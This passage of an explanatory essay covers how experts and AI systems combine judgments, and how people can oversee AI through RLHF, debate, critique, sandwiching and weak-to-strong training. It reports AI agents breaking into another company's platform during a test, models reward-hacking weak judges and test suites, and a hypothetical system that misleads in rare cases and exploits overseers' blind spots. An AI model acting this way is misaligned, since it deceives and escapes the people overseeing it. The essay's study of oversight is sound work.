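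w²e² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rae

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when w(a² + e² − 2rae) = a² − rae. The best weight on the expert is therefore

w = (a² − rae) / (a² + e² − 2rae)

The table keeps the expert's error at 1 and lets the AI improve.

| AI's error | Weight on expert if r = 0 | Combined error if r = 0 | Weight on expert if r = 0.5 | Combined error if r = 0.5 |
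|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |

An expert whose errors are twice as large as the AI's still deserves a fifth of the weight if the errors are independent, and reduces the AI's error from 0.50 to 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same expert adds nothing. In general the weight reaches zero when a = r × e. (For an even better AI the formula gives the expert a slightly negative weight, because the expert's larger error hints at which way both have gone wrong. That correction is too small and too hard to estimate to be of much practical use.)

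A veto is cruder than a weight because it lets the expert's "no" override the AI's score entirely. Suppose a laboratory makes any compound with a combined score of at least 6, and the AI gives a compound 6.5. The expert's typical error is one point. With equal weights, the expert blocks the compound by scoring it below 5.5. With a weight of 0.18, the expert would have to score it below about 3.7. An expert's mild doubt can therefore still decide a close call, but it should seldom overturn a confident prediction from a more accurate AI.

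These calculations assume that the laboratory knows a, e and r. If it has 30 past cases and measures a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73. With an AI error of 0.7, the best weight on the expert could then be anywhere from 0.30 to zero. Economists have found that combining forecasts with weights estimated from past data is often less accurate than taking a plain average, a finding they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes an adjustment that makes such weights competitive again. But a plain average works badly when the AI is much more accurate than the expert. In the bottom row of the table, with r = 0.5, averaging the two estimates would raise the error from the AI's 0.50 to 0.66.

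### How independent are the errors?

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On questions about future events, the correlation between their errors was 0.96, and combining the forecasts was no more accurate than using recalibrated human forecasts alone. On the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3%.

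When the researchers told the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments, its squared error rose by about a quarter. But its errors now tended to go in the opposite direction from people's (a correlation of −0.34), and the two sets of forecasts combined were about 6% better than people's alone. The contrarian forecasts were more useful even though they were less accurate. Similarly, a chemist with an unusual background may add more to an AI system than a slightly better chemist who learned from the same papers as the system did.

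A laboratory could also get its second opinion from another AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up when people check AI systems, such as whether a statement is true or a plan is unsafe. Online workers voting in groups of three were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the workers were right and Sonnet was wrong. The workers' mistakes were less correlated with an AI's (0.41) than two AI models' mistakes were with each other (0.60).

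That independence is easy to lose. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of online workers were right 37% of the time without help, but only 21% of the time when they first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. The comparison wasn't randomised, and specialists may be harder to sway than online workers. Still, an organisation that wants an expert's independent view should probably record it before showing them the AI's.

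Picking out the cases where the human is right is also hard. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for choosing between the two answers, mostly by comparing how confident each side was. Even with the best rule for each setup, the results were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better source. This is consistent with the pooled experiments, in which human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone.

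### Which private information lasts?

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a simple model to explain why an expert's errors and an AI's can be correlated. They treat all the information relevant to a case as a pool of equally informative clues. The expert and the AI each have some of these clues, and each one's estimate is the average of the clues it has. The more clues they share, the more correlated their errors are. The AI can access some clues, such as past records and test results, but not others, such as certain things a person has to observe on the spot.

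In an invented example, the AI can in principle reach 80 of 100 clues. The expert has 30 clues, including 10 that the AI can't reach.

| Stage | Clues the AI has | Shared with the expert | Correlation of errors | Best weight on expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 40 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| AI has everything within its reach | 80 | 20 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Sensors supply 8 of the expert's other 10 | 88 | 28 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

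As the AI improves, it gradually learns what the expert already knew, so the correlation rises. The earlier table held the correlation fixed, so it probably overstates the future value of the expert's veto. But the expert's weight doesn't reach zero until the AI has all the expert's clues.

An AI can learn some of what experts know, most clearly the literature. It can also learn to recognise patterns, such as the look of a tumour or an unstable molecule, at least where enough labelled examples exist. If an expert rejects suggestions mainly on the basis of such knowledge, those rejections are likely to become less useful with each new model.

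Facts that people observe at the bench or the bedside should stay out of the AI's reach for longer. A technician may notice that a powder has gone sticky, or a nurse may notice that a patient can't finish a sentence without stopping for breath. Local constraints may also stay out of reach, such as the only person who can run a certain instrument being on leave. But none of this is permanently private. Cameras can monitor the powder, an electronic notebook can record the failed batch, and a staff calendar can show who is away. Amin and colleagues note that new sensors would give the AI access to more clues.

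Laboratory robots also shrink the expert's share of the knowledge, because a chemist who no longer weighs and heats the powders doesn't see them go sticky. After a few years, the robot's logs may contain more direct observations of the reactions than anyone on the staff has made.

People's preferences differ from predictions because a better model can't correct them. For example, a patient may prefer two good months at home to six in hospital. Somebody still has to ask the patient, but an AI system could do that, since the doctor only relays the answer. As with a cost or a patent, it is usually best to tell the system about the preference and ask for a new suggestion, because a veto without a reason blocks one bad suggestion but doesn't prevent the next.

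### What happened in chess

Both players in a chess game see the whole board, so neither has private information about the position. Chess therefore shows how long human judgement alone can add something to a stronger machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played in the first event where both players could consult a computer, and between 2005 and 2008 eight "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and machines. Amateurs skilled with chess software won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters.

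Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. It evaluates the moves with Stockfish 4, a program from 2013. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choice of move most often, 85 came from freestyle, but freestyle's mistakes were slightly larger on average. The freestyle teams were apparently at least close to the best computers of their day, but these results don't show the overwhelming victory that people sometimes describe. Stockfish is also an imperfect measure, because a move too deep for it would have counted as a mistake.

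There is more evidence from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards describes overruling the programs and winning. In one game, an opening book recommended castling, and the programs of the time also favored it because it kept White a pawn ahead. But castling would have led to a dead drawn endgame because Black could block the position, and the programs couldn't calculate far enough ahead to find this. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame.

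Edwards later became world correspondence champion, and reports that by then neural-network programs had almost eliminated such wins. In one game of the final, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring an opponent into advancing a single pawn. Finishing the plan would have taken more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), setting aside a clerical error and a player who forfeited, the other 120 games of that final produced one ordinary win. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws and no wins partway through the next final.

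All those draws don't show that the humans contributed nothing, because good play by both sides in chess probably leads to a draw. A team slightly better than its program would therefore have little chance to prove it. A better test would be a match between teams and unaided programs, starting from lopsided positions. The closest example is a 2017 freestyle tournament, in which a program finished first and the best human-computer team came third.

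By Edwards's account, human judgement kept some value for about two decades after Deep Blue. It may lose that value sooner in other fields, because AI now improves much faster than the chess programs of 1997 did.

### Fifty physics problems

Theoretical physicists may already be near the end of this process for one part of their work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. One problem is to redo a published five-dimensional black hole calculation in four dimensions. This requires adapting the equations and writing a program to solve them numerically, with some care near the points where they break down. Each answer was one or a few numbers that would be hard to guess.

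GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web search, it still solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so the model must have memorised much of the literature. The one problem it missed both times was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved it either, and the solution relies on a slightly loose reading of the question.

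Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' own solutions. Vetoing Astra's work based on those solutions would have thrown out correct results.

A short calculation shows how the meaning of a disagreement changes. Suppose an expert's solution is right 95% of the time, the expert and the AI make mistakes independently, and two wrong answers never coincide. GLM 5.3, the weakest model in the study, solved 42% of the problems with web access. When the expert disagrees with a model like that, the expert is right 92% of the time. Against a model that is right 98% of the time, the chance is

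0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.019 / 0.069 ≈ 28%

When the expert and the AI disagree, the expert is now usually wrong. But the disagreement raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 2% to 29%, which is reason enough to check. The sensible response is to go through both solutions again, as Chandra and colleagues did, before rejecting either.

This applies only partly to laboratory science. The problems were well defined, everything needed to solve them was written down, and the experts could settle a dispute by redoing the calculation. A chemist's objection to a molecule may rest on something no paper contains, and settling it may take months of experiments. AI systems also have far fewer examples of failed syntheses to learn from than of correct physics.

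Even within physics, somebody has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into something that can be calculated before the calculation can start. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents tend to propose problems about uninteresting details, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They say they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. If they're right, a physicist's judgment that a problem isn't worth pursuing currently deserves more weight than a judgment that an answer is wrong.

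### When the errors may not be honest

The weighting formula assumes that the AI's errors come from missing information or poor reasoning. A veto also protects against a system that is pursuing something other than what its users want. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the company's most aligned model, but OpenAI also built a new test for the model based on that incident.

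A good track record is weak evidence that such a system can be trusted. It could be accurate in 9,999 routine cases and misleading in the one where misleading people serves its purpose. Its average error would be tiny, so a laboratory following the formula would ignore the expert. The correlation would also be misleading, because a system that can predict what an expert will approve can choose suggestions that fall into the expert's blind spots. The two would then appear to agree exactly where the expert's help was most needed.

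The value of a safety veto therefore depends on what it prevents, and the veto can be worth keeping even if the AI forecasts better than the expert. Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 consequential actions a year, such as releasing a batch of a drug or changing a robot's safety limits. The expert wrongly blocks 50 of them, at a cost of $1,000 each, and has only a 30% chance of catching a harmful one. With one harmful action a year, the veto pays for itself if the harm would cost more than about $170,000. A laboratory could reasonably accept the AI's solubility predictions without review and still require a person's approval for actions like these.

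In tests by Shi and colleagues, the workers were right and the AI wrong relatively often on questions about deceptive AI behaviour, which is some evidence that people can add something here. But AI help made the workers worse at spotting danger. They correctly judged 90% of one set of unsafe plans when working alone, and only 81% or 85% with the two kinds of AI help. Those plans were also simple enough for online workers to follow, and an expert may not be able to follow a plan from a system that knows much more than they do.

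## How can people oversee AI whose reasons they cannot judge?

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 hypotheses and an expert can't follow the reasoning behind any of them. Eighty are correct and 20 are wrong. Thirty of the correct ones contradict something the expert believes, and so do 15 of the wrong ones. An expert who rejects everything that seems wrong turns down 45 hypotheses, including 30 correct ones from which the field would have learned most. An expert who defers to the AI approves all 20 wrong ones, so the review has no effect.

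The expert's sense that something is wrong is still useful evidence, because the expert has it about 75% of the wrong hypotheses and only 38% of the correct ones. But among the hypotheses that seem wrong, the expert can't tell the 30 correct ones from the 15 errors. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge well unaided. Researchers have tested several in experiments, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that as of October 2026 there was no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

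### Rewarding what experts approve of

Companies train language models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer's truth affects training only as far as the raters can recognise it. If experts approve one kind of hypothesis 80% of the time and another kind 30% of the time, training will favour the first kind, even if it is right only 40% of the time and the second is right 70% of the time.

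Scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own, so a model trained on their approval would probably learn to propose such ideas. It could also learn which arguments persuade them. Either way, experts would reject fewer suggestions, which would look like progress even if the suggestions were no better.

The best-known evidence that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people is shaky. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators then approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but hardly any more of it was correct. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training.

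*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-analysis in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the original study's code. The code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and it gave the reward model no story. When the critics restored the full stories in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead.

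Still, a judge who has never seen the story is in much the same position as an expert who can't check an AI's reasons, since both can reward an argument only for sounding good. (The comparison isn't perfect. The model in the original experiment mostly couldn't see the answer either, so it had little to learn except persuasion, whereas an AI that knows more than its judge at least has the option of being right.)

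Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give a cleaner demonstration, with an AI as the judge. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model on hard maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model judged its answers correct. They used an answer key only to measure the model's true accuracy. The judge's approval kept rising during training, but true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Without the answer key, the researchers would not have known when to stop training.

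### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns to point out errors in each other's case. A judge who knows less than either system then picks a winner, and in training the winner gets the reward. Irving and colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. For example, two systems might disagree about whether a drug candidate will survive in the stomach. If the dispute comes down to whether acid breaks one particular bond, a chemist may be able to settle that point without understanding the rest.

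In experiments before 2025, debate gave mixed results, and it mostly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technical claims that few people know much about. About half of their 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed is likely to misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

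| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs. But with only about 90 individual judges, 58% isn't reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Voting looks more useful, though the researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from the same people's answers. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

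Human judges also respond to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by anchoring the judge on early information. Judges shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. However, training an AI to win debates would similarly select for arguments that sway judges.

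When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to debate, the weaker model's judgement was swayed by length in early runs. One copy of the model solved a maths problem, another criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. Each copy's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic soon won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw.

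With that limit, the judge went on telling right answers from wrong ones much longer than it had without a critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the weak judge had cost. The gain is only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more when there is no answer key to show when to stop.

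It is less clear how long debate would keep working. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

An expert who judges a debate can still base their vote on a doubt they can't explain. But they have to weigh it against two fluent arguments, and the debate will cover it only if one of the debaters happens to raise it. Sometimes a debater will, and may even put it into words for the expert, as researchers did when they interviewed the neonatal nurses. No debater will mention the batch that decomposed in the freezer last spring if no AI has a record of it. A debate for scientific use should therefore let the judge add facts and ask questions, and let the debaters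 respond.

### AI as the judge

An AI judge would be cheaper than a panel of scientists and could read every debate. But in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, AI judges benefited less consistently than people. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. (Both started far ahead of the human judges and so had less to gain.)

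AI judges may also favour AI work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, six recent models all fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

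If a laboratory asked such a model to choose between its own research plan and an expert's alternative, it could reject the expert's plan even if that plan were better. The laboratory could use another company's model as the judge, but this may not help enough. Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of two AI models overlapped more than those of a model and a person. An AI judge also sees only what is written, so it can't consider an objection that the expert can't put into words.

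### An AI that points out flaws

In assisted critique, AI looks for possible flaws, and a person checks them and makes the decision. Checking a possible flaw is often much easier than finding it. A chemist may not notice that step 7 of a long synthesis destroys something added in step 3, but can confirm it in a minute once the AI points it out.

CriticGPT, a 2024 system, caught more bugs in code than individual people did. But people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own study, at Google DeepMind, is one of the few in which people and AI together did better than either alone. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. An AI that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, and online workers voting in groups were right 80.6%.

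The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to human workers. The workers judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI, so dividing the work raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help to improve the workers' judgements on these hard sentences. Only showing workers the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly raised overall accuracy.

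That evidence raised individual workers' accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64%, compared with 62% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made workers less accurate than they were without help where it was wrong. With evidence-only help on the hard sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

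Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the workers who saw evidence took part later than those who didn't. In a further round with more experienced workers, dividing the cases and giving the workers no help resulted in 90.3%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing these workers the AI's full output made them less accurate. Scientists judging proposals in their own field are probably more like the experienced workers than the new ones.

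Offering alternatives doesn't seem to solve the problem of persuasive wrong answers. Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from an AI in random order, each with a short rationale and none marked as the AI's favourite. On a set of questions about deceptive AI, when the favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random. The rationale for the AI's favourite was presumably more convincing.

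Showing experts evidence without a verdict leaves more room for tacit knowledge than giving them a list of flaws to confirm or dismiss, because they still have to reach a conclusion and can let an unexplained doubt count. A list can exclude that doubt. If the AI critic finds nothing wrong with a molecule, a chemist who is uneasy about it has no way to record this. The form therefore needs an option such as "I have doubts but can't say why".

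### Testing oversight while experts still know the answer

Researchers cannot easily test an AI oversight method on questions nobody can answer. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed in 2022, tests the method on questions that experts can answer. The AI is more capable than a group of non-experts but less reliable than a group of experts, hence the name. The non-experts answer the questions with the AI's help, using the oversight method under test, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts' answers. If the non-experts do as well as the experts, the same method might one day help experts supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

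Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using answer keys instead of live experts. Their 1,886 questions included two hard sets that contained a lot of science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, online workers voting together got 44% right and GPT-5-mini got 68%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the workers got 12.5% and GPT-5-mini got 19%. Across all the questions used to compare the two, people were right and the AI wrong only 8.9% of the time.

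The researchers showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 191 questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But it rose by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and only 5 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People had mostly learned to agree with the AI when it was right, which is not much use as oversight because the AI would have been right without them.

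Breaking questions into smaller parts and having people answer the parts the AI was unsure of worked better on some subjects. It raised people's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam by 18 points but did not help them detect deception. Xu and colleagues think the parts covered what a conversation was about but missed whether somebody in it was lying. The method could similarly lose a scientist's sense that a proposal is incoherent as a whole, since every part may look fine.

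Sandwiching could also show how much an expert's tacit knowledge is worth, because the non-experts answer without it by design. If online workers with AI help matched medicinal chemists at predicting which molecules dissolve, the chemists' feel for solubility would no longer be needed. But the test would have to use molecules that somebody has already measured, and success on those wouldn't guarantee success on chemistry that no expert understands yet.

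### A weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, researchers fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for a human who is less expert than the AI. The strong model can end up more accurate than the weak one because its earlier training already gave it a better representation of the subject, and the labels only have to indicate which part of that representation to use.

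How well this works should depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a chemist labels 1,000 molecules as stable or unstable and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them, and a strong student may learn the true pattern and get nearly everything right. If the chemist instead labelled 200 stable molecules as unstable because they looked unfamiliar, the student can easily learn "unfamiliar means unstable" and repeat all 200 mistakes. So the method, like a model of chemists' preferences, could remove random mistakes but not a bias that follows a clear rule.

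According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students still do worse than models trained on correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the basic method fails on cases unlike those the student trained on, and that the student often does worse on them than its weak teachers. New discoveries are cases of this kind. The paper's own method, which learns how much weight to give each of several weak teachers, improved results on unfamiliar cases by over 30%.

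Weak-to-strong training uses the teacher's labels without requiring reasons, so it can preserve a tacit judgement that debate would leave out. Some newer versions could discard that judgement. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some of the teacher's labels harm the strong model, so they train a classifier to identify questions the model can answer and use the model's own answers for those. This makes sense if the teacher simply knows less than the model. But if an expert rejects a molecule because of something the model has never encountered, the model may be confident and wrong, and the procedure would replace the expert's label with the model's mistake.

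### Letting a test decide

People don't have to judge an argument, or even understand it, if they can check its conclusion. The clearest case is a machine-checked proof. An AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. A mathematician who feels that such a proof must be wrong should trust the check over the feeling.

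Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that a program sorts lists but asks only for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Experts' unexplained unease remains useful here because it can alert them that a correctly proved theorem is not the one they wanted.

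In science the test is usually an experiment. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. After a positive result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is

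0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

After a negative result, it is about 5%. Both results are useful, but a third of the positive ones would be false. A proof checker, by contrast, leaves almost no doubt about whether a proof is valid.

A weak test can mislead people just as a weak judge can. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, each problem had 34 tests on average, but the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were still partly wrong. The study's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, so the size of the effect is doubtful. A drug-design model rewarded for results in one cheap assay could similarly learn to produce molecules that interfere with the assay.

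Some checks fall between a proof and an experiment, such as looking up a reference or redoing one line of a calculation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. If a false claim passes one check 40% of the time, it would pass five independent checks only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). That figure does not apply when the same misunderstanding affects all five checks, because they are then far from independent.

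Two AIs can also help choose what to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AIs work together instead of each trying to win. They would reduce their disagreement to a few simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. In a laboratory, scientists might check one of those points with a measurement that takes a day.

An experiment can fairly test a tacit objection, because an expert can predict that a reaction will fail without saying why, and the result shows whether the expert was right. The difficulty is choosing what to test when a laboratory has 1,000 AI proposals and money for 20 experiments. Fang and colleagues expect scientists to keep making that choice. If scientists reject every proposal that looks wrong, they will never test the surprising ones that are correct, unless the laboratory reserves a few of the 20 experiments for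 proposals they would otherwise reject.

### Teaching experts what the AI knows

Oversight would be easier if experts understood more of the ideas an AI uses. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, plays better than any person and seems to use ideas that human players lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new chess concepts from the program, along with positions that illustrate each one. They showed these positions to four top grandmasters, and all four got better at solving them.

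The grandmasters learned from examples, as an apprentice does, which suggests that a program's knowledge can be tacit too and still pass to people. A medicinal chemist might learn the same way from pairs of molecules that chemists consider equally good but a model ranks very differently, provided someone has measured which molecule in each pair is better.

Results from four players show that such teaching is possible, but not how well it works in general. Chess is also a favourable case because AlphaZero's strength was beyond dispute before anyone tried to learn from it, and players can test an unfamiliar idea by playing out the position. A model that proposes drug targets has no comparable record. If one of its concepts were wrong, experts who learned it would lose the feeling that might have led them to reject the model's mistakes.

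Teaching experts with a model changes their tacit judgement instead of overruling it, so a chemist who has learned from a good model should reject fewer molecules merely for looking strange. But the chemist's mistakes will also become more like the model's, and the more alike they are, the less weight the chemist's opinion deserves. A laboratory could guard against this by teaching only some of its chemists at first and comparing their forecasts with the others' on molecules it makes and tests, including some that the model gets wrong.
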